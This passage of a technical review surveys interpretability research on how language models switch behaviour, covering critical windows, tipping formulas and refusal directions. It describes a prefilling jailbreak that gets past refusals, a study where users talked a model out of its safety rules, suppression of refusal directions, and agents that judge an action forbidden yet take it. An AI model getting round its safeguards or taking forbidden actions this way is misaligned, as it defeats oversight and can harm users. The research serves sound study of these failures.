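A good fit to an S-shaped curve does not show that a language model weighs hypotheses. Transformers also contain attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, and this copying becomes more reliable as the prompt gets longer. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of words produced by random walks through a network that linked each word to a few others. The network was either a grid or a ring, and some prompts mixed the two.

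The belief formula fitted the results, and the model needed more text to commit to the grid than to the ring. The grid takes more information to describe, so the researchers think the model initially assigns less probability to complex structures. But they compared only two networks, and any other difference between the grid and the ring could explain the result equally well. Their interventions are more informative. When they replaced late-layer activations in a ring prompt with those from a grid prompt, the model came to favour grid neighbours, including pairs of words that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. Simple copying from the prompt can't explain the effect on those pairs, though it appeared only at later layers than the effect on pairs that were in the prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the whole structure operate together.

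Direct evidence also counts against ideal Bayesian updating. If an ideal Bayesian generates new observations from its own predictions and updates on them, its predictions should not drift in a predictable direction. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models broke this rule on simple statistical tasks. The formula can still usefully summarise their behaviour, even if it doesn't describe the process that produces it.

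If steering changes a prior, its effect should persist as new evidence arrives, since the formula adds the two. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Future* with records of coin tosses. When they kept the steering vector on throughout, it added a constant to the log odds, consistent with the formula. They also added the vector only once, at the end of the record, and then showed the model sixteen more tosses. At most 12% of the steered change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, whereas about 42% of a difference produced by real tosses remained. A neutral passage of the same length did not erase the steered change, so the new evidence must have done so. In a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, the one-time change lasted about as well as one produced by real tosses.

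So steering resembles a change of prior as long as someone keeps applying it. A single push can produce the same answer, but its effect doesn't last as long, at least in the two smaller models. Li and colleagues propose that these models recompute the evidence from the text each time instead of keeping a running count, so nothing in the text sustains the effect of a one-time push.

Their results also complicate the meaning of *N*, because the weight of the same evidence depended on how the prompt presented it. Across nine models, it took between 20 and 53 new tosses to balance 64 old ones when the prompt listed the old tosses one by one, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only their totals. An ideal observer would treat the two formats alike. The belief model's constants would have to change with the format, so a transition point measured with one format may not hold for another.

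### More than two options

The formula has a single boundary because it has only two hypotheses. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several concepts at once. They stopped a language model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The ratings traced smooth paths through a low-dimensional space, and weighted sums of the activations predicted them well. Steering towards happiness bent the path towards the happy part of the space. A switch in such a space could happen at any of several boundaries, and the direction of steering would matter as well as its strength.

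The researchers did not write a new equation for when the ratings change, because they found that the effect of each sentence in a story varied too much from text to text to model directly. One sentence may change nothing and the next may reverse the mood. In a list of matching examples, every item counts as evidence for the same behaviour, so *N* is easy to count.

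## How a few generated words fix the rest of an answer

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next. In the previous section, examples supplied by someone else built up as evidence for a behaviour. The model's own words can have the same effect. If the model happens to pick a word that is more typical of browsing than of coding, the text looks slightly more like a browsing session, which makes another such word more likely. This feedback can sustain a behaviour for pages, even though the computation for each token starts again at the first layer.

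In *Blink of an eye*, Li and colleagues used a known trick for getting around a model's refusals. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmful requests and began its answers for it with progressively more of the phrase "Sure, here is how to". The share of harmful answers jumped after only a few of these words. The researchers chose the words in this experiment, but in ordinary use they come from random sampling, so chance can commit the model in the same way.

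### Cutting an answer and regenerating the rest

Li and colleagues treat everything a model might write as a mixture of kinds of text. If kind *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the outputs and *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability of text *x* within that kind, the model's overall probability of writing *x* is

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …

The kinds can be any division that interests the researcher, such as right and wrong answers, or stories about cats and stories about dogs.

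Researchers can find where a text's kind becomes fixed by cutting off its ending and letting the model write a new one. If they remove only the last few words of a story about a cat, the cat has already appeared, so the new version will still be about a cat. If they cut far enough back to remove the first mention of the cat, the new version may be about a dog. The critical window is the stretch of text over which lengthening the cut changes the new versions from all being one kind to being a mixture.

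Their main theorem makes this exact. It measures how much two distributions differ by their *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let *S* be a narrow group of texts, such as cat stories, and *R* a wider group that contains it, such as all pet stories. Suppose that after a cut of a certain length, two things are true of the beginnings that remain:

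- those from *S* and those from *R* are nearly indistinguishable (TV ≤ ε);
- those from *R* and those from all other texts hardly overlap (TV ≥ 1 − ε²).

If the model completes beginnings from *S*, the results will then be distributed almost like *R*:

TV(regenerated texts, R) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2),

where *W* is the total share of texts outside *R* divided by the share inside it. In the example, the cut removes the cat but leaves the pet, so the model writes pet stories with cats and dogs in their usual proportions. If pet stories make up half of all texts, *W* is 1, and an ε of 0.05 gives a distance of at most 0.085.

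The proof relies only on the fact that a longer cut can't restore information that a shorter one removed, so it applies to any kind of text. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a window is short, or even that one exists, since the two conditions may never hold for the same cut. In one of the paper's examples, solving a maths problem is a random walk in which a strong solver steps the right way with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with 0.5 − Δ. The width of the window is then proportional to 1/Δ², however long the solution is, so two solvers that differ only slightly remain hard to tell apart for many steps.

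### From one in a thousand to even odds

A few words can make even a very rare kind of text likely. Suppose that one coding session in 1,000 turns into browsing, so the odds of browsing start at 1 to 999. Each word that is ten times more likely in a browsing session than in a coding session multiplies those odds by ten.

| Such words so far | Odds of browsing | Probability of browsing |
|---|---|---|
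| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | 90.9% |

As in the previous section, equal steps in the log odds (here about 2.3 per word) barely change the probability at first, then change it quickly.

The theorem requires stronger evidence for rarer kinds of session. If *R* contains only the browsing sessions, *W* is 999, and the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0014. The theorem therefore guarantees that a session will remain a browsing session only if the beginnings of browsing and coding sessions are almost perfectly distinct.

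Li and colleagues' two-mode model of the Yellowstone episode is an extreme version of this case. Its critical window is the few tokens over which coding and browsing sessions diverge. For harmful requests, the window opens at the first token because safe answers begin with a refusal. The two-mode model assumes that the modes hardly overlap after the window, which makes the switch hard to reverse. Training a language model on texts that start badly and then recover would create overlap, so a bad start would no longer determine the outcome.

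### Critical windows in real answers

Li and colleagues first tested the theory on a task where they knew in advance where the windows should be. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to fill in five blanks, choosing between "Pirate" and "Ninja" in the first sentence, "Dog" and "Cat" in the second, and so on. They then cut the answer at different points and regenerated the rest, using 10,000 generations in total. The probability of getting the original answers back jumped exactly where each choice appeared. A single answer can therefore have several windows, each narrowing the possibilities further.

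The next test used three models and seven benchmarks of maths and reasoning questions. For 400 questions from each benchmark, the researchers cut the model's reasoning at a series of points, regenerated the rest 100 times from each point, and recorded the proportion of runs that gave the same final answer. They counted a critical window wherever this proportion rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. Answers with a window were less accurate than answers without one in every model and on every benchmark. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

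| Model | Answers with a window, MATH benchmark | Accuracy difference, MATH | Range over the seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 41 | 15 to 73 |
| Phi-3-7B | 30.2% | 36 | 21 to 50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.6% | 46 | 3 to 55 |

This doesn't show that critical windows cause mistakes, because a question's difficulty alone could produce both. A window requires the proportion to rise by more than 0.5, so the proportion must start below 0.5, which means the model was more likely than not to give some other answer. That happens much more often on hard questions than on questions the model nearly always gets right.

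Windows don't occur at either extreme of temperature, because the model always writes the same text at temperature zero and every token is random at an extremely high temperature. Between 0.1 and 1.0, their frequency and size changed differently in each of the three models.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) located the change more precisely. They generated 64 continuations from each token position in a solution and looked for tokens after which the share of correct answers dropped sharply. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was factoring 1,092 into primes and wrote a 7 where it needed a 3. Most continuations from that point were wrong.

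The researchers tested whether such tokens matter by generating new continuations of incorrect solutions from just before and just after the first sharp drop. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school maths problems, 60% of single attempts succeeded when they started before the token, and 23% when they started after it. The two starting texts differ by one token, so this is good evidence that the token itself lowers the chance of success.

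The damage is often reversible. Of the 358 solutions with at least one such token, 32.4% still reached the right answer. When Qwen3-4B solved one competition problem, its chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, though neither token was where it miscalculated. Its chance recovered to 0.80 after it wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

Models also differ in how early they settle on an answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) generated 16 continuations from every sixteenth token in the reasoning of 16 models. It defined commitment as the point after which one answer always kept at least 80% of the continuations. Models trained to follow instructions committed earlier and changed their leading answer less often than their base versions. A higher temperature delayed commitment.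 But single solutions by the same model on the same benchmark differed more from one another than the averages for different models or benchmarks did. Some changes in the leading answer may be noise, because two nearly tied answers can swap places by chance with only 16 continuations.

### Why nobody can foresee the draw

If a model samples exactly from the mixture, the expected probability of each kind never changes. Suppose the probability of browsing is 0.1%, and a particular word has a 50% chance of coming next in a browsing session and a 5% chance in a coding session. The word appears about 5% of the time and raises the probability of browsing to 0.99%. The other 95% of the time, the probability falls to 0.053%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 0.1%.

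Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal what they hold now. Any other quantity that changes at random can be split into a predictable trend and a martingale, but here the trend is zero.

Reading every activation just before the draw would reveal at most the probability of each outcome, because the draw depends on random numbers from outside the network. Probes that forecast behaviour can detect that the risk has risen, or that the text has already settled the outcome, but they can't predict which word the sampler will pick.

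The rule also limits false alarms. If a kind of answer starts with a probability of 0.1%, that probability can reach 50% in at most 0.2% of answers, since otherwise its average would rise. An alarm set at 50% would therefore go off rarely, but up to half of its alarms would be false. *Just on Time* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the chance that the second most likely token later overtakes the first falls at least in proportion to the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's.

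Plots of real answers can make switches look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues' curves show the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave, so they have to end near 1. An observer who didn't know the final answer would see the probabilities of several answers rise and fall.

The rule holds for language models if "the probability of browsing" means the proportion of continuations that end in browsing, and if the sampling method stays the same. This is true even though the models do not sample exactly from a fixed mixture and their predictions drifted in the tests described in the previous section. The rule can therefore be used to check Ko and colleagues' results. They classify many of their sharp drops as "deterministic", meaning that the model was more than 99% sure to choose that token. Such a token can't lower the actual chance of success by more than one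 percentage point, because nearly all continuations from just before it already include it. But Ko and colleagues counted only drops of more than ten points, so the deterministic cases, which make up 48% of the drops in Qwen3-8B and 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, are probably noise from using only 64 continuations. The comparison of 60% with 23% avoids this problem because it used new continuations.

The limit applies only to the random draw. A user's message or a web search result comes from outside the model and can shift the probabilities in a way that someone who knew it was coming could predict. A model that always chooses its most likely token makes no random draw, so any switch in its output follows from the prompt and the weights.

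### A formula for switches without chance

Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, propose that many switches are deterministic in this way. In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), they derived a formula for when the output of a single attention head changes from acceptable to unacceptable. They tested a version of the formula on real models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026).

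A vector represents each item in the text, which may be a word or a whole sentence. *B* stands for acceptable output and *D* for unacceptable output, such as "round" and "flat" when the topic is the Earth's shape. The attention head takes the dot product of the latest item with every item so far, and turns the results into weights that favour similar items. It then forms the weighted average of these items, **c**. The next output is *B* if **c**·*B* is larger than **c**·*D*, and *D* otherwise. The margin is the difference between these two dot products.

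Suppose the prompt favours *B*. Each new *B* joins the text and pulls the average towards *B*. This would make the output more stable if *B*·*B* were larger than *B*·*D*. But if *B*·*D* is larger, every acceptable output brings the text closer to an unacceptable one. The number of *B*s before the first *D* is

n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) · exp(P·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) · exp(B·B/T)],

rounded up to a whole number. The sum runs over the items *P* in the prompt, and *T* is an effective temperature that determines how strongly the head favours similar items. The top of the fraction is the prompt's total pull towards *B*, and the bottom is the pull towards *D* that each *B* adds.

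Johnson and Huo illustrate this with *A* = (0.4, −0.3), *B* = (0.8, 0) and *D* = (0.9, 0.5), where *A* is a neutral item. With *T* = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

- *A*·*B* = 0.32 and *A*·*D* = 0.21, so each *A* pulls towards *B* by 0.11 × e^0.32 ≈ 0.1515.
- *B*·*B* = 0.64 and *B*·*D* = 0.72, so each *B* pulls towards *D* by 0.08 × e^0.64 ≈ 0.1517.

For the prompt *AA*, *n** is 0.3030/0.1517 ≈ 1.997, which rounds up to 2, so the output is *B*, *B*, *D*. Adding two items *C* = (0.2, 0.2) between the two *A*s reduces the pull towards *B* to 0.0213, because each *C* pulls towards *D* by 0.12 × e^0.16 ≈ 0.1408. *n** falls to 0.14, which rounds up to 1, so the switch comes one step earlier. If *C* is (−0.2, −0.2) instead, *n** rises to 3.34 and the output stays acceptable for four steps.

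In this example the switch also sustains itself. *D*·*D* is 1.06 and *D*·*B* is 0.72, so each *D* makes another more likely.

The formula ignores the order of the prompt, although order can matter. If the two *C*s come last instead of in the middle, the head compares everything with a *C* at the first step. The averages then give *D* immediately, but the formula still gives 1.

### The role of vector length

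A delayed switch requires *B*·*D* to exceed *B*·*B*, which is impossible if all the vectors have the same length, because no vector of that length has a larger dot product with *B* than *B* itself. In the example, *D* has a length of about 1.03 and *B* a length of 0.8, and this difference allows *B*·*D* to exceed *B*·*B*.

Vectors in real networks can differ in length, so the condition can hold. But the predictions then depend on how researchers measure length. Johnson and Huo represent *B* and *D* by averaging the activations for six phrases each, and such an average is longer when the activations point in similar directions. They use ordinary dot products, which depend on length. When they compare only directions, the differences between *B* and *D* are typically 10 to 100 times smaller.

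### How well the formula predicts

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, using three prompts per model and having the models always choose the most likely token. The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, after they excluded two that were too close to call. They report that a coin toss would do this well about three times in 10,000.

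Most switches were immediate, so always guessing "immediate" is a better baseline than a coin toss. That guess was right in 13 of the 18 cases, and the formula was right in 16. A method with the same accuracy as the guess would get 16 or more right by luck about 9% of the time. Even this calculation treats the 18 cases as independent, although they involve the same three prompts and related models.

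The definitions also make some of the agreement almost automatic. The prediction is "immediate" if the combined activation of the prompt and the first generated token has a larger dot product with *D* than with *B*, and the token-level measurement of an immediate switch relies on essentially the same comparison. Johnson and Huo also ran a more informative check, in which another language model, Claude, classified 704 generated sentences as acceptable or not. Their own labels matched Claude's. These classifications agreed with the token-level measurement on whether unacceptable output occurred in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the word "flat" shifts the activations towards *D* although the sentence is correct. However, the unacceptable category also included off-topic or degenerate sentences, which models this small often produce.

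Johnson and Huo cite a campaign group's test of ChatGPT as evidence that the mechanism extends to large models. In that test, 53% of 1,200 responses to risky prompts were harmful, and the same prompt could produce both harmful and harmless responses. They note that this variation is consistent with prompts close to the boundary, where sampling decides the outcome. They could not calculate *n** without access to ChatGPT's activations, so the test does not check the formula.

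### Many layers

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the theory to any number of attention layers. The output switches when the final activation's dot product with *D* − *B* passes through zero. In their simplified network, that activation is a weighted average of the prompt *A* and the *B*s generated so far. As the *B*s accumulate, the prompt's share of the average shrinks, and the switch comes when it reaches

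B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)].

For the vectors above, this is 0.08/0.19, or about 42%. In the single-head example with the prompt *AA*, the prompt's share is 59% after one *B* and just under 42.1% after two, which gives the same answer as before. Extra layers keep more of the prompt in the average, so they delay the switch.

The simplified network leaves out the feedforward parts and most of what attention learns. To test whether attention alone could cause a switch, Huo and Johnson removed the feedforward parts and the normalisation from GPT-2. The output still fell into repetition, though the words and sometimes the timing changed. Attention alone can therefore produce one kind of switch, but repetition is a much simpler failure than dangerous advice.

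In seven models, including one with 12 billion parameters, the rule correctly classified 19 of 21 cases as immediate or delayed. Huo and Johnson acknowledge that the two classes are unequal in size and that the cases are not independent. The 12-billion-parameter model contributes only three cases, so the result gives little information about how the rule works at that scale.

The rule is a low-dimensional claim because it uses a single projection, onto *D* − *B*, to determine the side of the boundary. But the researchers choose new *B* and *D* phrases for each topic, so the direction changes too. The tests therefore don't show that one direction works across topics.

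Rerunning the same prompt with random sampling would help distinguish this account from Li and colleagues'. If a strong pull in the activations causes the switch, most runs should switch at nearly the same place. If a randomly sampled word causes it, many runs should never switch, and the others should switch at different places. Both causes can operate in the same model, because a random word matters most when the margin is already small.

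### Dialogues that break an instruction

Most of these experiments concern single answers, but a small study posted on a forum looked for sudden switches in conversations of up to 50 turns with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In 14 dialogues the model was told never to use contractions such as "don't", and in 12 a user tried to talk it out of its safety rules. The model broke its instructions in 21 of the 26 dialogues, most often around turn 10. The experimenter classified 20 of these breaks as sharp and one as gradual.

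The switch may look sharp partly because of how it was measured. A single contraction breaks the rule, so the first violation looks sudden even if the probability of a contraction had been rising slowly for many turns. The experimenter also recorded activations only every fifth turn up to turn 30, so a change that took four turns could look like a jump between two recordings. If the dialogues followed similar scripts, that could also explain why so many broke the rule at about the same time.

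Activations from the 21 dialogues in which the model broke its instructions formed tight clusters, with 16 in one cluster, four in another and one on its own. Activations from dialogues in which it followed its instructions were more scattered. The experimenter interpreted this as the model falling into an attractor, a state that draws in nearby states. But the model followed its instructions in only five dialogues, all about contractions, because it failed in every safety dialogue. Five cases are too few to establish that compliance is more varied than failure.

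A direction calculated from the contraction dialogues was also active when the model broke its safety rules, which suggests that the two failures have something in common. The direction could be a general signal of breaking instructions, or it could track something simpler that changes in any long conversation, such as a more casual tone. The experimenter didn't edit the activations to find out which. The experimenter also saw no increase in variability before the breaks, although some theories of tipping points predict one.

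The study also leaves open whether the first violation causes the later ones. After one contraction, the conversation contains an example of the forbidden behaviour, and the model may continue the pattern. An experimenter could test this by replacing the first contraction with its full form and letting the conversation continue. If the model then followed the instruction for many more turns, the first contraction would be causing the later ones. If it soon used another contraction, the cause would be earlier in the conversation.

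## How many directions a switch depends on

Near any single point on a smooth boundary, one direction is always enough to determine the switch, so an experimenter who studies only one prompt and slight variations of it will always find a one-dimensional switch. A test of the low-dimensional claim has to check whether directions found in some situations also determine the behaviour in very different ones.

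### A test of the claim

The *gradient* of the margin at a point is the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and on the boundary it is perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary is flat everywhere, the gradients at all its points are parallel. If it bends, they point in different directions. When the margin depends on only *k* projections, all the gradients lie in the same *k*-dimensional subspace, which suggests the following test:

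1. Collect many varied situations in which the agent might do either of two things. In each, find an activation on the boundary, for example by blending the activations of two runs that behave differently until the margin is zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each of these points and scale it to length one.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the gradients' total squared length they account for. Keep the first *k*.
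4. In new situations, take two runs that behave differently, with activations *h* and *h′*. Replace *h* with *h* + *UU*ᵀ(*h′* − *h*), where the columns of *U* are the *k* directions. This exchanges the projections on those directions and leaves the rest of *h* alone. Check whether the first run now behaves like the second.
5. Repeat the exchange with random subspaces of *k* dimensions, and with the whole activation.

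Suppose the delivery robot recharges only when its battery is low and its destination is far away. Let *a* rise as the battery drains, let *c* rise with the distance left, and let the margin for delivering be 1 − *ac*. The margin's gradient is (−*c*, −*a*) in these two directions and zero in the layer's other 510. At the boundary points (0.5, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), the gradients scaled to length one are (−0.97, −0.24), (−0.71, −0.71) and (−0.24, −0.97). Their leading direction, (0.71, 0.71), follows the sum *a* + *c* and accounts for 82% of their total squared length. The remaining 18% lies along (0.71, −0.71), which follows the difference *a* − *c*.

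The table shows the robot's margin in two pairs of runs, before and after an exchange.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own *a* and *c* | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| *a* and *c* in the other run | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0.2 |
| Margin before the exchange | 0.50 (deliver) | −1.25 (recharge) |
| Exchange the sum only | −1.19 (recharge) | −1.56 (recharge) |
| Exchange the difference only | 0.69 (deliver) | 0.71 (deliver) |
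| Exchange both | −1.00 (recharge) | 0.40 (deliver) |

The leading direction alone changes the behaviour in the first pair but not in the second. Testing only pairs like the first would suggest that one direction is enough, but the boundary depends on two. Two random directions out of 512 would transfer, on average, 2/512 (about 0.4%) of the difference between the runs, so the behaviour would almost never change.

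The number of situations also limits how many directions an analysis can find. Three boundary points give three gradients, which span at most three dimensions, so they can't show that a boundary depends on ten directions.

### Readable directions that the network ignores

A probe can't replace this test, because the direction it finds may be perpendicular to the gradient of the margin, in which case moving along it has no effect on the behaviour. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a case in which a linear probe could read the moral framing of a question from a language model's activations. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that determined the model's verdicts, and the framing had no measurable effect on them.

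In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) found something similar in small language models they trained with reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. Probes perfectly distinguished legal boards from boards that can't occur in a real game, at every layer tested, yet the models proposed ordinary moves on both. The models' behaviour therefore didn't depend on information that was available in their activations, although the training didn't teach them to reject impossible boards and the probes may have relied partly on the number of pieces.

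### How an exchange can mislead

Exchanging part of an activation shows causal influence, but the influence may run through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) explains how this can happen. Activations vary with the input along a *disconnected* direction, but this variation has no effect on later layers. A change along a *dormant* direction would affect later layers, but the input never causes one. Exchanging the activation along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Exchanging it along a mixture of the two does, because a difference in the disconnected part produces a change in the dormant part.

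Their toy network has three activations, and its output is twice the second plus the third. Changing the input by *s* moves the activations by (*s*, 0, *s*), so the output changes by *s*, entirely because of the third activation. The two runs differ by *s*/√2 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third activation. Exchanging along this direction therefore adds (*s*/2, *s*/2, 0), and the output again changes by 2 × *s*/2 = *s*. This exchange has the same effect on the output as exchanging all three activations, but it doesn't change the third, which is the only one through which the input normally affects the output.

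The same thing can happen in a real model. Makelov and colleagues studied a task where a language model completes a sentence with one of two names. Exchanging the activation along one direction in a feedforward layer lowered the margin between the names by 46.7%, while exchanging the layer's whole activation raised it by 8%. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful, and disputed that the route was dormant.

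Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every exchange with an exchange of the whole activation at the same place, a check that works whichever side is right. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. This happens in the robot's first pair, where exchanging the sum lowers the margin by 1.69, exchanging the difference raises it by 0.19, and exchanging both lowers it by 1.50.

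The excess can be large. Let θ be the angle between the average change in the activation and the gradient, and suppose every situation shares the same gradient. The most effective single direction then has

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole activation. The median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

They tested this in 14 language models with distributed alignment search, a popular method that trains a direction so that exchanging it produces the desired output. When the training kept rewarding a larger effect, exchanging the learned direction had a larger effect than exchanging the whole activation in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, its effect was typically within about 3% of that target. Inside six small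 models, training for a larger effect produced a direction that exceeded the whole activation's effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, exchanging the learned direction changed the output even though exchanging the whole activation had no detectable effect, but most of these changes were small.

A single trained direction that produces a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses only one. Gradients also point along dormant directions, so the test above may count directions along which ordinary inputs never move the activations. An experimenter can rule these out by checking how much natural activations vary along each direction.

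### Refusal as a direction and as a cone

Researchers have studied the number of directions most closely for refusal. Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a single direction determines whether a language model accepts or refuses a request. Strengthening activations along this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing them made models refuse fewer harmful requests.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions with the same effects and found cones of them. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They also found refusal directions that stay independent when someone intervenes on one of them. This condition is stricter than being perpendicular, because later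 layers can mix perpendicular directions.

The dimension of a cone is the number of perpendicular directions that can each push the model across the boundary, which may be far larger than the number needed to locate the boundary. For example, a model might refuse when the sum of five activations exceeds 13. If a harmful request sets each of them to 3, the sum is 15 and the model refuses. Setting any one of them to zero lowers the sum to 12, so the model complies, and raising any one of them far enough makes the model refuse a harmless request. All five directions therefore control refusal, and so does every direction in the five-dimensional cone they form. Yet the boundary is flat, and one projection, the sum, is enough to tell which side an activation is on.

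Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Still, strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

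The two results are compatible. If each direction were the sum of a common part and an unrelated part of equal length, the cosine between any two would be 0.5, and the common part could produce the shared effect. The similarity under strong steering is also limited evidence, because steering that makes a model refuse nearly everything doesn't show what distinguishes one request from another in ordinary use.

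When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or otherwise unsuitable requests. One direction therefore comes close to controlling safety refusals, but refusal in general depends on more than that direction. Using sparse autoencoders, they also found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to certain kinds, which is consistent with this conclusion.

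### Judging an action and taking it

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same few directions control both an agent's judgment that an action is forbidden and its choice to take that action. If they did, pushing the judgment across its boundary would change the action too. The tests used Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. In each scenario, the agent could carry out an action that a stated policy prohibited. The model either labelled the action ALLOW or BLOCK, or chose between it and other tool calls. In 60 held-out test scenarios, Qwen judged the action correctly and still preferred it 16 times, Mistral 35 times and Gemma all 60 times.

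The researchers computed the gradients of two margins, one for ALLOW over BLOCK and one for the forbidden call over its alternatives. They used singular value decomposition to obtain a judgment subspace from the first set of gradients and an action subspace from the second, each with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. They took the gradients at each scenario's activation, not at boundary points. They measured overlap by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, which gives 100% if the subspaces are identical. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces in a space of 5,120 dimensions would overlap by 16/5,120, or 0.31%.

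They then took a direction that steers the agent away from the forbidden call and split it into a part inside the judgment subspace and a part outside it. They scaled both parts to the same length and measured how much each lowered the margin for the forbidden call.

| Model and layer | Overlap of the subspaces | Random overlap | Effect of the inside part | Effect of the outside part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
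| Qwen, layer 32 | 2.50% | 0.31% | 0.011 | 0.123 |
| Mistral, layer 24 | 0.87% | 0.31% | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 3.28% | 0.30% | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Gemma, layer 48 | 7.13% | 0.30% | −0.012 | 0.000 |

The subspaces overlap only slightly more than random ones, and most of the control over the action lies outside the judgment subspace. The overlap is highest at Gemma's layer 48, but the part inside the judgment subspace shifts the action in the wrong direction there, so directions that the subspaces share need not serve the same function in each.

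Removing 16 of 5,120 dimensions takes little away from almost any direction, which makes the strong effect of the outside part less surprising. That effect shows that the action doesn't depend on the judgment directions, but not how many directions it does depend on. The size of the subspaces doesn't show this either. To check stability, Chen and colleagues built each subspace twice, from separate halves of the scenarios. At 16 dimensions, the two versions overlapped by 42% to 55%, far more than the judgment and action subspaces overlapped with each other. But each half supplied only about 20 gradients for each tool, and 16 directions will capture most of 20 gradients even if the boundary depends on hundreds of directions.

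The steering experiments confirm the separation more directly. Pushing along the judgment direction reliably moved the label towards BLOCK, but at every strength it had less than 11% of the action direction's effect on the choice of tool. The researchers then put the judgment and the action in one run, with the word BLOCK fixed in the text. A push just before that word moved the judgment margin by 4 to 19 units but changed the later action no more than a random push did.

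The written word had more influence. A prompt that contained BLOCK instead of ALLOW lowered the margin for the forbidden call by 0.10 to 0.15. In another experiment, the researchers replaced Mistral's activation just before the judgment with one from a matching scenario in which the policy allowed the action. They also made the reverse replacement. In 10 of 120 cases this changed the label that Mistral then wrote, and the action margin moved by 0.13. In the other cases it hardly moved. The judgment thus affects the action mainly through the text, as the previous section would suggest. (All these effects are changes in the margin, and some may be too small to change which tool the agent would call.)

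### One feature behind tool calls

Calling a tool at all may be simpler than choosing a permitted one. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. The comparison uses a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and breaks down the activations of both models into one shared dictionary of features. In the paper's preferred design, part of the dictionary is reserved for the tool-trained model.

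Amplifying a single feature from that part raised the tool-trained model's rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points, and adding more features gave no further gain. In a crosscoder without the partition, the best result was 70 points and took 33 features, but most of that gain needed only one feature, which gave 47.5 points, and two gave 57.5. With 40 prompts per test, the uncertainty on each figure is about 16 to 21 points either way. The researchers also picked the best setting from many and did not retest it on new prompts. But the result doesn't depend on one layer, since a single feature gave a gain of at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers they examined.

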